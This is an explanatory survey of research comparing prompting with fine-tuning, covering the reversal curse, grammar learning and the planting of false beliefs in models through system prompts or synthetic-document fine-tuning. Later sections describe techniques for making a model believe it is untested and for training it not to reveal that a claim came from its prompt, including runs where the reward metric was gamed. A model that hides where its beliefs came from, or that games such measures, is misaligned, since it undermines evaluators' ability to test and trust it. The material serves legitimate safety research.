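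Comparing context with fine-tuning requires a task that has clear boundaries and is new to the model. If the test questions were in the model's original training data, it can score well by either method without learning anything.

A fair comparison gives both methods the same examples and runs each at its best settings. Fine-tuning results depend on the step size and the number of passes through the data, while prompting results depend on factors such as whether the examples are repeated. This comparison does not control for compute.

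The score must also be comparable between the two copies, which is a problem for NLL. The prompted copy predicts a test string after a long list of similar strings, while the trained copy starts from an empty prompt. One copy's lower NLL may come from this difference in format rather than better knowledge of the pattern.

Ghosh and colleagues therefore test whether each copy gives correct strings a lower loss than incorrect ones. Their score is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen correct string has a lower loss than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gets 0.5 and perfect separation gets 1. Suppose a copy gives three correct strings losses of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5, and three incorrect strings losses of 1.1, 1.6 and 1.9. Seven of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.78. If the prompt's format adds 0.5 to every loss, the AUC is still 0.78.

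### The reversal curse

The plainest difference between the two methods concerns single facts. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts about celebrities, such as that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". In 30 of the facts the name always came first, and in another 30 the description did. A further 30 appeared in both orders, to help the model learn that such statements are reversible. With 30 wordings of each fact in each order, the set had 3,600 documents. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, then answered questions as follows:

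| Order in training | Correct when the question keeps the order | Correct when it reverses the order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The model had learned the facts in one direction only. Given a description, it assigned the correct name no more probability than a random name from the set. Changing the model size or training settings did not help, nor did using a set of 40,000 documents.

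When the fact was in the prompt, GPT-3 reversed it almost perfectly. Across four model sizes and both orders, accuracy was 100% in seven of the eight tests and 96.67% in the other.

The loss function may explain why. Training on "A is B" reduces −log p(B | A), the negative log-likelihood of B given A, but this loss doesn't reward the model for predicting A after B. Berglund and colleagues suggest that the gradient step may store information about B in the model's representation of A, without storing information about A in its representation of B. When "A is B" is in the prompt instead, B comes after A, so attention can carry information about A into the vectors at B's position. When the question mentions B again, attention can match it to the earlier mention and retrieve A.

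The reversal curse is not an absolute limit on fine-tuning. In the controlled experiments of *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), training on both orders made forward and reverse accuracy nearly identical. The models did understand inverse relations, so the paper attributes the failure to left-to-right prediction. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the training data in a different way and raised a 1-billion-parameter model from near zero to 50% on reversals.

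Even when a fix works, the model may use what it learned less flexibly than a fact in its context. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studied training methods that make a model predict hidden words from the text on both sides. These methods improved reversals, but linear probes and other measurements suggested that the models stored each direction as a separate entry rather than storing one fact they could use in both directions.

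### Putting the whole dataset in the prompt

In the 2023 test, the prompt contained the relevant fact right before the question, while the trained copy had to recall it from among 90 facts. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They put entire datasets in the context of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 Google model, and fine-tuned the same model on the same data. For the largest datasets, the prompt held only a random eighth of the documents, because many facts appeared more than once and longer contexts caused interference. If anything, this put the prompted copy at a disadvantage.

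They scored each answer by checking whether the model gave it a higher likelihood than the wrong alternatives. Like the AUC, this compares probabilities within one copy, so a difference in format matters less.

| Test | Training data | Fine-tuned copy | Prompted copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed celebrity facts | 3,600 short documents | Near zero | Near ceiling |
| Reversed comparisons of made-up things | 1,000 sentences | Worse | Somewhat better |
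| Syllogisms about made-up things | 69 examples | Above chance | Much better |
| Reversals within a web of facts | 2,200 longer documents | Above chance | Clearly better |
| Categories with one known fact | The same 2,200 | Poor | Barely better |

The celebrity result slightly exaggerates the missing link between description and name. The test offered four names, so a model that only failed to reverse the fact would score about 25% by guessing. The trained copy scored near zero because it also always preferred the wrong names that it had learned to produce at the end of a sentence, whatever description it saw.

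The syllogisms required the model to combine two statements. For example, it had to conclude from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" that all troff are yomp. The trained copy did better than chance, perhaps because word associations alone lead to the right answer for some forms of syllogism. They do not for most forms, and the prompted copy did much better than the trained copy on those.

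The web of facts described 110 categories of animals and objects, using real-world relations but invented words. If "gruds" means dogs, "abmes" mammals and "rony" warm-blooded, the documents include the facts that gruds are abmes and abmes are rony, and the model must judge whether gruds are rony. Fine-tuning partly overcame the reversal curse here, though the prompted copy still did better. Related facts can help with reversals, so a model trained on "birds include eagles" might still judge that eagles are birds if it has also learned that eagles have wings. Both methods struggled when the training data gave only a category's parent and the model had to infer everything else.

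### Training on the missing conclusions

Lampinen and colleagues then used the prompted model's strength to improve fine-tuning. They asked a model to rephrase and reverse individual sentences. They also gave it the whole dataset, followed by one document, and asked it to write out what that document implied in combination with the others. With these inferences added to its training data, the fine-tuned copy did nearly as well as the prompted copy on the celebrity facts and better on many of the other tests.

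The original data already implied the added sentences, so plain fine-tuning had failed to use information that was there. However, the copy with the added sentences had more text to train on, and most of the reasoning had happened in context, before training. The result shows that weights can store the conclusions, but not that ordinary training will produce them.

In a follow-up, *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on two sets of facts, adding inferences to the training data for only one. On the other set, the model did no better than with plain fine-tuning. This suggests that the model learns the particular inferences it is trained on, not a general ability to draw them.

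Training the model to reason at length before answering was more successful. A separate model first wrote sample reasoning that recalled relevant facts and checked possible answers. After fine-tuning on these samples, the model was trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. It then did about as well on syllogisms as a copy with the whole dataset in its prompt, and the improvement carried over to facts it had never practised reasoning about. The trained model still relies on context, though, because writing down the facts it remembers puts them in its context, where attention can combine them.

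Reversals remained difficult when no other chain of facts led to the answer. The model could guess a name, recall that person's description and check whether it matched. This worked better than answering without reasoning, but the checks were unreliable, and the copy with the facts in its prompt still did much better. A model must recall a fact before it can reason about it, and the cue in a reversed question may not retrieve a fact learned in the other direction.

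The same gap appears with ordinary words and more realistic facts. Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), in *New News*, wrote 75 hypothetical news items and five questions about the consequences of each. One item defines the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y, and one of its questions is to find the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. The items are plausible and do not contradict known facts, unlike many of the false claims used to test belief depth. Qwen 2.5 models with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters answered the questions well with the news in context but poorly after plain fine-tuning on it.

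To narrow the gap, Park and colleagues had the model write questions about each news item and answer them with the item in context, then trained it on the questions and answers alone. For the larger models, this worked nearly as well as prompting in mathematics and coding. But when the news item was also included before the questions during training, the models learned almost nothing.

The gradient explains this well. For a single-token answer with probability p, the training signal on that answer's score is proportional to 1 − p. If the model gives the answer a probability of 0.05 without the news, the signal is 0.95. If the news raises the probability to 0.99, the signal drops to 0.01, 95 times weaker. A context that already makes the answer likely leaves little error for training to correct, so the better a model uses a fact in its context, the less it learns about that fact from training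 on the same document. Lampinen and colleagues suspected a similar effect when splitting their augmented documents into separate sentences improved training.

### Where more examples favour training

Prompting did not always do better than fine-tuning. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words, the prompted copy scored considerably lower. They suggest that a model uses a long context less well when the words in it are unfamiliar. A smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse with prompting than with plain fine-tuning on some tests, including syllogisms. All the tests used Gemini models, though other researchers had seen the reversal curse in several model families.

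Lampinen and colleagues also invented a procedure for rewriting mathematical expressions, loosely modelled on taking a derivative. One rule turns bˣ into xᵇ, and another replaces "sin" with "meep". The models had to infer the rules from examples and apply them in new combinations. Prompting scored higher with few examples, but its score hardly changed as the number grew, while fine-tuning kept improving. This preliminary result on one task shows that a longer prompt can fall behind fine-tuning as the data increase, even if it starts ahead.

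A simple theory predicts this pattern. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, compared a predictor that memorises the label for each input with one that averages the labels in its context, giving more weight to similar examples. After N encounters with the same input, the memorising predictor's excess error is roughly

((C − 1) / 2) · ln(N) / N

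where C is the number of possible labels. With 10 labels, this comes to 0.21 after 100 encounters, 0.031 after 1,000 and 0.004 after 10,000. If labels are free of noise, the loss of the other predictor has a floor, which one can write as

r · (1 − εC) / (r + (1 − r) · e^(2√B)) + ε · (C − 1)

Here r is the share of examples in the context whose label differs from the right answer, ε is a small probability that the predictor always reserves for every label, and B limits how strongly it can favour similar examples. If one example in eight has a different label, with ε at 0.001 and B at 1, the floor is about 0.028. By this estimate, memorising overtakes the context after slightly more than 1,000 encounters.

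The floor depends on the share of irrelevant examples, so a context of 8,000 examples has the same floor as a context of 8 if the share is the same. Larger windows help this predictor only if they contain a higher proportion of relevant examples. A real transformer can favour relevant examples more sharply, so its floor may be much lower, but the theory still explains why more data can help fine-tuning more than in-context learning.

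Chan and colleagues also found that fine-tuning Gemini Nano, a small Google model, to memorise certain data could reduce its ability to learn from context. In many of Park and colleagues' training runs, models likewise became worse at answering with the news in context as they learned it, though longer training often restored the ability. Comparing a prompted copy with a fine-tuned copy does not show how well a model would do with both methods together.

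### What many-shot prompts gained against fine-tuning

Bertsch and colleagues made the first large comparison at long context lengths in 2024, and prompting did better than the theory might suggest. With relatively few examples, prompting generally beat LoRA on the same model. On most of their datasets, LoRA never caught up, even with more examples than the prompt could hold. Full fine-tuning usually scored highest, but only with far more data than fitted in the context window. On a dataset with 151 labels, neither kind of fine-tuning beat prompting with the same number of examples, probably because a classifier needs a lot of data to learn so many labels.

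These gains seem to have come mainly from finding relevant examples. When Bertsch and colleagues let examples attend only to nearby blocks of the prompt and the first block, blocks of 50 bank queries were enough to reach 95% of the accuracy of full attention. With fewer than 10 queries per block, accuracy fell close to zero, so examples need some neighbours to be useful. Beyond that, adding more blocks helped much more than letting distant examples interact.

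Their accuracy figures support the same conclusion. A Llama-2 model with a 4,000-token window, using examples chosen by word overlap with each question, beat a version with an 80,000-token window and random examples on four of five classification datasets. On the bank queries, the short-window model scored 93.2% and the long-window model 88.1%. If the long prompt had taught the model a much better general rule, a short list of similar examples should not have beaten it. The short prompt's examples were chosen from the whole training set, however, so this compares two ways to use a dataset, not equal amounts of text.

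Stronger models also gained less from many examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, both from 2024, stopped improving fairly early on the 151-label task, and some of their improvement came from learning which labels were valid. On such a task, a model can match a fine-tuned classifier by finding a similar example and copying an allowed label, while learning much less than fine-tuning might teach.

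### Learning an invented language

Ghosh and colleagues designed their experiment so that looking up a similar example would not be enough. They used probabilistic grammars, which build strings by repeatedly replacing symbols according to rules with fixed probabilities. In one grammar, the symbol A10 becomes either "3 1" or "1 2 3", with equal probability. A single starting symbol expands into sequences of lower-level symbols, level by level, until it becomes a long string of digits. The strings have nested structure, as sentences do, but no meaning, and the models were very unlikely to have seen them before.

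The study covered 18 open models from six families, with 0.5 billion to 13 billion parameters. It used two grammars, each written in digits, in letters and in tokens that are rare in ordinary training data. The researchers gave each model between 1 and 1,024 training strings and tested it on 1,024 new ones. They fine-tuned all the weights for 50 passes and used the best pass for each model. They also tried repeating the examples in the prompt up to 16 times, but any repetition made the results worse. In the main test, each incorrect string differed from a correct one by a single added, deleted or replaced token.

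When fine-tuned on enough strings, such as 512, all 18 models reached an AUC above 0.99, and larger models had no consistent advantage. Prompting gave much more varied results. With up to 32 examples, the most that fitted in every model's context window, the average AUC was 0.78 for the Qwen and Mistral families but 0.59 for Llama 3, not far above guessing. Newer or larger models did not always do better. Llama-2-7B beat Llama-3.1-8B, and the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model beat the 12-billion one.

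For most models, the fine-tuned copy's lead over the prompted copy grew with more examples. When prompted, three models of about 7 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Mistral and Llama-2 families, came close to their fine-tuned scores. Prompting was also more sensitive to which tokens were used, and did worst with rare ones, even though the grammar was the same. This fits with Gemini's trouble with nonsense names. Fine-tuning can adjust how the model represents an unfamiliar token, while a prompted model has to use the representation it already has.

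If a model's context window holds all the training strings, a prompted copy of the model has access to everything a fine-tuned copy learned from. In *When Thoughts Become Memory*, Chlon and Huang (2026) prove that the fine-tuned copy's average advantage is then at most the amount by which the prompted copy falls short of the best prediction its context allows.

The researchers also changed between one and five rules of the original grammar and tested whether each copy of the model could recognise strings from the new version. The two methods did about equally well, even though fine-tuning had given the model more precise knowledge of the original language. Both succeeded only on the grammar with one changed rule.

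This is a different kind of generalisation from the one Lampinen and colleagues tested. The conclusion of a syllogism follows from the training data, so a model that misses it has failed to use what it learned. The rules of an altered grammar don't follow from the original, and a model that had learned the original perfectly might reasonably reject strings that break the original rules. The tie is therefore weak evidence about how well either method draws conclusions. On MNLI, a set of questions about whether one English sentence implies another, fine-tuning was better both on the kinds of text used in training and on others. Ghosh and colleagues caution that some models may already have been trained on MNLI, and that the boundary between its kinds of text is unclear.

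### Do the two copies become more alike?

The most direct evidence on convergence is the correlation between the two copies' losses on the same test strings. It is high if the strings that are easy for one copy are also easy for the other, even if one has lower losses overall. The correlation was positive but below 0.8, and it tended to fall as the number of examples increased, so the copies were most alike when both had only partly learned the language.

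The correlation falls as examples are added, which is the opposite of what we would expect if more examples made prompting act like fine-tuning. The grammar gives every string a definite probability, so two copies that had learned it perfectly would agree on every string, and their correlation would be 1. The fall means that the copies were not both approaching those probabilities over the range tested, but it does not show that their losses moved further apart in absolute terms. If all the losses bunch together as learning improves, small individual errors can lower the correlation even while the gap between the copies shrinks.

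Longer prompts did not seem likely to reverse the trend in these models. Ghosh and colleagues tested prompts of up to 1,536 strings, or about 77,000 tokens, and compared the loss on new strings with the loss on strings already in the prompt. A model should predict a string better if it can copy it, so the second loss is a practical lower limit for the first. In Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have context windows of 128,000 tokens, the two losses met. Adding more examples after that did not improve either loss, and both rose near the upper end of the tested range.

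The experiment used only base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions or act as assistants, and none had more than 13 billion parameters. The ranking of prompting ability across models used at most 32 shots, too few to make a long context. The step size was not tuned widely, and LoRA was not tested. Ghosh and colleagues expect larger models to improve under both methods, so that fine-tuning keeps its lead. But fine-tuning already scored above 0.99 at every size, so it has almost no room to improve on this test. If larger models are better at learning from prompts, the difference in scores can only shrink, although the two copies might still disagree about individual strings.

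### Which method generalises further

Whether fine-tuning or prompting generalises better depends on the task, despite the common claim that fine-tuning "goes deeper". For reversals and for conclusions that combine several facts, plain fine-tuning usually generalises less widely than prompting, at least in models that are good at using their context. For a regular pattern with many examples, such as a grammar, fine-tuning usually generalises better to new cases of the same pattern. Neither has a consistent advantage when the pattern changes. They performed equally well on altered grammars, and fine-tuning did better on unfamiliar kinds of text in MNLI.

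A likely reason is that the methods process the facts at different times. A prompted model has all the facts in its context when it reads the question, so attention can combine the two that matter. Fine-tuning happens before anyone asks the question, and its gradient improves only the predictions that occur in the training text. If no document puts two facts together, nothing in the loss directly rewards the model for connecting them. Strings from a grammar, by contrast, all use the same few rules, so each gradient step improves predictions that later strings also require.

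The company's 500 dialogues could contain both kinds of information. Every reply uses the same clipped, formal style, which suits fine-tuning. But suppose one dialogue mentions that sale items are final purchases, and another that customers cannot return final purchases. The model must combine these two facts to answer a customer who asks about returning a sale item, and the prompted copy is more likely to do so correctly.

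## Are beliefs planted by context as deep as beliefs trained in?

The facts in most of these comparisons contradicted nothing the models already knew. When a planted claim conflicts with the original training, it also matters how firmly the model holds the claim when challenged. In the main comparison to date, a system prompt (the text a developer places before a conversation) got a model to apply false claims about as widely as fine-tuning did, but the prompted model gave them up much more readily. The prompts were far shorter than the training data, so the result doesn't show what a long context would do. A later experiment got much firmer beliefs from a single sentence in the prompt by first training the model to trust it, which suggests that the depth of a belief depends on more than the length of the context.

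### Planting a false fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, wrote 24 false claims and tried to make Llama 3.3 70B believe them, one at a time. "Believe" is shorthand here for how the model behaves and what its activations look like. They sorted the claims by how plausible the model was likely to find them:

| Class | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance |
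| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete seals its own cracks by absorbing methane from the air |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 |
| After the knowledge cutoff | 5 | The US abandoned its April 2025 tariff plan within days |

(The knowledge cutoff is the date at which a model's training data end.)

For each claim, they wrote a "universe context", which is several paragraphs describing a world where the claim is true, including invented studies, dates and consequences. They then planted the claim in three ways.

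For prompting, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 system prompts meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers kept the most effective one. For direct model editing, they used AlphaEdit, which overwrites the association between a subject and an object, such as cake baking and 350°F, in the weights of one layer. For SDF, a language model wrote 40,000 documents that took the claim for granted, including news articles, textbook pages and academic papers. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned the model on all 80,000 with LoRA. The LoRA update had rank 64, although rank 1 also worked well after ten passes through the documents.

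AlphaEdit did badly nearly everywhere. It can replace one object with another, but a story with many connected parts does not break down neatly into such replacements, and using more rewordings of each claim did not help. Changing the weights therefore does not guarantee a deep belief.

### Using the claim

To measure generality, Slocum and colleagues set tasks that depended on the claim without mentioning it. For one false claim, that bakers should bake cakes at 450°F, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, advise on safety in commercial kitchens, and estimate how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false version of the world or the true one.

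Both the prompted copy and the SDF copy used most of the claims in all three kinds of task, but they used the egregious ones less often. They also gave the false answer as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English, although the SDF documents were all in English.

The SDF copy needed varied documents to apply the claim broadly. A model trained on 40,000 paraphrases of the universe context answered direct questions just as well but applied the claim less in other tasks. The prompted copy did not have this problem, even though its prompt contained only one description. This fits the earlier results on syllogisms and news items, where prompting also beat plain fine-tuning.

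### Defending the claim

Only the prompted copy dropped the false claim when challenged. In one test, the researchers told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. Asked about the Kansas vote, the SDF copy still replied that the amendment had passed, by 52% to 48%, while the prompted copy correctly replied that voters had defeated it. In another test, the researchers showed each copy a text containing the false claim and asked what was wrong with it. The prompted copy pointed to the result of the vote, but the SDF copy quibbled about a detail and repeated that the amendment had passed.

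In the longest test, a second model argued against the claim for four turns. The SDF copy generally kept defending the claim and sometimes tried to persuade its opponent, citing details from the universe context such as high turnout in rural counties. The prompted copy often backed down. In the Kansas debate, it finally conceded that its account was "problematic", but didn't quite say that the amendment had failed. Beliefs may also shift in ordinary conversation, where nobody is trying to change them.

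More reasoning did not weaken the trained beliefs. The researchers trained six of the claims into Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before answering, and asked it to check its beliefs for contradictions. Up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning made almost no difference, and the model changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases. This may only show that reasoning models have had little training in doubting what they think they know.

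The first test may favour SDF. When an instruction warns of a planted falsehood, the prompted copy has the claim a few lines away in its context, but for the SDF copy it could be anywhere in what the model has learned. With the web pages mixed in and a further adjustment to the training, SDF models could almost never name the planted claim when asked directly. Part of their robustness may therefore come from being unable to tell where the claim came from. This cannot explain the debate results, because there the opponent attacked the claim itself and not its source.

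The researchers also tested whether prompting amounts to pretending. A pretending model and a believing one can give the same answers when nothing is at stake. The researchers told a model to pretend that a claim was true, then put it in situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm. For subtle claims and events before the cutoff, the pretending model stuck to the false version much less often than the SDF copy did.

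### What the probes detected

The difference between the methods is less clear in the model's internal activations. Slocum and colleagues trained a linear probe to tell true from false statements, using 200 simple claims about which category a company, plant or artist belongs to. They then applied it to the planted claims and the facts those claims replaced. After either prompting or SDF, the probe classed most of the planted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. The egregious claims were again the main exception.

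On this measure alone, a prompted belief looks as deep as a trained one. But when the researchers added the warning about false fine-tuning, the readings for the prompted copy fell further than those for the SDF copy, so its representation of the claim depended more on the rest of the context.

In a stricter test, the researchers looked for any consistent difference between planted falsehoods and real knowledge. They planted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts they had left alone. For each of the 60 topics, they trained a new probe to separate true from false on the other 59, then tested it on that topic. The probes detected the prompted falsehoods and most of the SDF ones, but missed all five SDF events after the cutoff and three of the five before it.

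The model may still believe a claim that the probe flags. The synthetic documents often described their claims as surprising, and the probe seems to have relied partly on this, since one of its components responded to whether something was normal or expected. Another component responded to hypothetical scenarios, which more strongly suggests doubt.

Training in a belief also leaves traces in a model's activations that ordinary knowledge does not. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that SDF biases activations towards the planted topic. It also found that using fewer documents or mixing in unrelated text reduces this bias, but affects how far the model accepts the claim. Slocum and colleagues could detect the planted topic from the model's activations on unrelated web pages. The SDF copy is therefore a useful standard for judging the prompted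 copy, but not a perfect example of natural knowledge.

### Where training is brittle too

SDF worked poorly on the egregious claims. The model trained on cubic gravity used the cubic law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Neither prompting nor SDF did well on these claims when the model was shown the true and false versions side by side and asked which was more likely.

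A claim's plausibility to the original model was a good predictor of how well planting worked. Before any planting, the model chose between the true and false versions of each claim in multiple-choice questions. The log-probability it gave the false version accounted for about 60% of the variation between claims on most later tests. Egregious claims also gained more from extra documents. The Bayesian account predicts both results.

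Combining the two methods did not reliably strengthen belief. Adding the system prompt to an SDF model slightly strengthened belief in the subtle claims and the events before the cutoff, but significantly weakened belief in the egregious claims. Perhaps emphatically asserting something absurd in the prompt makes the model examine it.

### How much text each copy had

A typical SDF document has about 500 tokens, so 40,000 documents come to 20 million tokens. Slocum and colleagues also trained on smaller sets:

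| Documents | Tokens | Million-token windows | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 250,000 | 0.25 | Little belief |
| 2,000 | 1 million | 1 | Belief starts to appear between here and 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 5 million | 5 | Strong for subtle claims and events before the cutoff |
| 40,000 | 20 million | 20 | Further gains, mainly on egregious claims and harder tests |

At 500 tokens each, 2,000 such documents would fill a million-token window, leaving no room for the question. Training only begins to work at that number of documents. Llama 3.3 70B has a window of 128,000 tokens, which holds 256 documents, so even the smallest training set would not have fit in the prompted copy's context. The 10-million-token window claimed for Protea would hold 20,000 documents, half of the main set.

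The prompts used almost none of the available space. In one variant, the researchers put the universe context in the system prompt and followed it with 20 sample exchanges, of which eight gave false answers about the planted claim and 12 gave true answers about unrelated things. Even at 500 tokens each, the eight would total 4,000 tokens, or 1/5,000 of the SDF text. This many-shot version did better than the universe context alone but worse than SDF. According to the paper's main account, it also did worse than the best of the 20 system prompts, though according to a caption it improved on them. The small gain from 20 exchanges is some reason to try 2,000 documents, but it isn't enough to predict the result.

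A token in the context also has a different effect from a token in training. One system prompt roughly matched 20 million tokens of fine-tuning at getting the model to apply a claim to new tasks, so the context was far more efficient per token. No prompt made a claim survive debate as well as SDF did, so Slocum and colleagues' results can't be used to calculate a similar ratio for debate.

A matched test would give the trained and prompted copies the same documents, which now looks feasible for plausible claims. Slocum and colleagues found that, with the number of training steps fixed, using far fewer distinct documents did not weaken belief in plausible claims, although cutting the number from 40,000 to 2,000 lowered belief in one egregious claim from 80% to 50%. The trained copy could go through 2,000 documents 20 times, while the prompted copy read them all in a million-token window. Lampinen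 and colleagues ran experiments of a similar form, but with facts that did not conflict with the models' prior knowledge. The test also needs a model that accepts a million tokens and that the experimenters can fine-tune, so outsiders could not use GPT-6 Astra.

### Whether more documents are more evidence

On the Bayesian account, 2,000 documents may count as far fewer than 2,000 pieces of evidence. Someone who finds 2,000 articles on cubic gravity in a prompt might reasonably conclude that one person put them all there to make a point. After that, the next article adds almost no evidence because its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

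Fine-tuning appears not to discount documents in this way. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the SDF documents to cite famous institutions, invented ones or none at all, and this hardly affected belief in the claims. They also put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false, but this weakened belief only in the egregious claims. The original model could easily recognise such documents as untrustworthy when asked, but training on them still changed its beliefs.

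For information given in context, by contrast, the apparent source made a large difference. When models received the same universe contexts in different ways, system prompts had the least effect and web search results had the most. User statements fell in between, and had more effect the more authoritative they sounded. For most classes of claim, false search results moved the original model about as far towards the false version as true search results moved an SDF model back towards the truth. A trained belief that survives four rounds of argument can therefore weaken considerably after the model reads one convincing page.

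The main comparison gave the prompted copy its claim through the least persuasive channel, so it may understate what a context can do. However, the search tests used only open questions, and a model might abandon a claim it picked up from a web page just as quickly in a debate.

Training can also produce a shallow belief if the model treats the text as a role to play. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations whose system prompt labelled a claim false and told the model to pretend it was true. When they removed the prompt, the model did not believe the claim. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. If so, a prompt might produce a deeper belief in a model that had learned not to treat the prompt as a role to play.

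### Training a model to trust its prompt

Safety testers sometimes want a model to believe something false, for instance that nobody is testing it, and SDF needs a new fine-tuning run for every such belief. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) instead tried to get one model to believe any claim placed in a labelled "facts" field in its system prompt.

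They generated about 10,000 false claims in 31 subject areas, along with documents that treated each one as true. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write a document that assumed whatever claim was stated in a prompt field. The loss covered only the document, so the model learned to write as if the field's contents were common knowledge. The training data also included true claims, so that the model would not learn to associate the field with falsehood, and ordinary questions with an empty or irrelevant field, so that it would otherwise behave normally.

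The model was tested on claims it had never seen. The belief rate is the share of responses that act on the claim without mentioning the field or the system prompt anywhere, including in the written reasoning. On simple questions, the rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after 10,000. Most of the gain came from the first 100 claims. Each tenfold increase after that added about 0.1, which cannot continue for long because the rate cannot exceed 1.

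The number of different claims seems to have mattered more than the number of documents about each. In a separate run with 40 claims, one document per claim gave a belief rate of 0.21, and 500 documents per claim raised it only to 0.32. The model had to learn to trust the field in general, and more text about the same few claims did little to help with that.

For comparison, Sutradhar and Roger made 25 ordinary SDF models, each trained on 10,000 documents about a single claim. On causal questions and rough estimates, the prompted model acted on its claim nearly as often as these models, except for events after the knowledge cutoff. It did worse when a question assumed the truth, such as a question about the best ferry routes for seeing New York when the claim in the field was that the city is in the Himalayas.

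It was also weaker under push-back. The researchers asked about a claim, then twice told the model that reliable sources contradicted it. In a version of this test with 80 claims, the original model still held the false claim at the end of 0.6% of conversations, compared with 47% for the trained model given the same one-sentence prompt. The SDF models kept the false claim even more often.

Prompting had fewer side effects, however. When asked whether invented minerals, rivers and companies were real, the original model gave "real" an average probability of 0.008, the model trained to trust its prompt gave it 0.116, and the SDF models gave it 0.343. Training on one falsehood may have made the SDF models more likely to accept others.

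### Naming the prompt as the source

In one test, the original Qwen3-8B went along with a false claim in 30% of responses. About three quarters of those responses cited the prompt as the source, as did nearly all such responses on tests that required applying the claim. These answers were closer to "according to the information provided" than to the model's own assertion. Scoring only the final answer would count an attributed claim and an assertion as the same belief.

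A belief is shallower if the model can name its source, because a claim with a known source is easy to give up. If a user disputes the claim, the model can withdraw it without revising its other beliefs. SDF doesn't tie the claim to a source, so the model has to treat it like the rest of its knowledge.

Slocum and colleagues found that beliefs about events after the knowledge cutoff were the easiest to plant by training, since the model knew nothing to the contrary. Sutradhar and Roger's prompted model did comparatively poorly on such events because it tended to attribute them to the prompt. Their explanation is that the model has no other knowledge of these events, so it names the only place it has seen them as the source.

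A larger model showed the same tendency more strongly. After similar training, Qwen3.6-27B acted on unseen claims about 90% of the time, but did so without mentioning the prompt in at most 20% of responses. If more capable models are better at tracking where information came from, their prompted beliefs may stay shallow even as their context windows grow. One model is weak evidence for this, and Sutradhar and Roger tuned their method mainly on the 8-billion-parameter model.

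### Reading disbelief from the activations

A model may leave the prompt unmentioned and still treat the claim as false internally. To check, Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into words. Take the activation vector h at some layer. A small change in h would change the vector at the final layer, from which the model picks its next token. The Jacobian is the matrix that gives the size of that change. Averaging over sample texts gives one fixed matrix J for each layer, and the vector

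J · h

approximates what h contributes to the final layer. Passing it through the model's own output step produces a ranked list of tokens. The list can include words that the model never writes.

The researchers counted how many of the top ten tokens meant something like "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. The figures below are averages of this count over the middle layers, taken just after the model finished reading the claim in the field.

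| Model | False claim | True claim |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.534 | 0.007 |
| SDF, trained on this claim | 0.006 | |
| SDF, trained on a different claim | 0.324 | |
| Trained to trust the field | 0.013 | 0.010 |

The original model seems to represent the false claim as false as soon as it has read it. The model trained to trust the field shows no such sign, and neither does an SDF model reading its own planted claim. Lenses fitted to each trained model gave the same result, which suggests that the sign isn't missing merely because fine-tuning changed the activations too much for the original model's lens to read.

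The lens detects signs of disbelief, and their absence is weaker evidence of belief, because a model could go along with a claim without ever coming close to producing the word "false". Slocum and colleagues' ordinary probes give reason for caution, since they classed prompted claims as true in a model that dropped those claims when challenged. The two studies' results also differ for untrained models, as the original Qwen3-8B clearly flagged its prompted claims. This could be because Qwen was much smaller than Llama 3.3 70B, or because Qwen read a bare sentence while Llama read the most convincing of 20 prompts.

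### Training against the measure

Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to stop the model from mentioning its prompt. A response received a reward of 1 if it acted on the claim without naming the field or the system prompt, and 0 otherwise. The belief rate rose, matching the SDF models on some tests, and the model held its claim in 55% of push-back conversations, up from 47%.

The researchers warn against taking these gains at face value. The reward is almost the same as the belief rate, so training directly optimized the measure meant to detect its effects. A model could score well by learning not to mention the prompt, without changing how it regards the claim. The researchers used different kinds of questions for training and testing, but this only shows that what the model learned carries over to new questions, not whether it learned to believe the claim or to avoid mentioning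 the prompt.

Their failed attempts show how easily the measure can mislead. An early reward gave credit for indirect references to the prompt. The share of responses that followed the claim reached 95%, but on direct questions 78 to 93% of those responses cited the prompt. In another run, the learning rate was too high, and the model stopped reasoning almost entirely while the belief rate reached 100%.

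The lens results give some independent support, since the reward did not depend on activations. After reinforcement learning, the model more often gave up claims under push-back if they had more signs of falsity (a rank correlation of −0.37). This relationship was absent before reinforcement learning.

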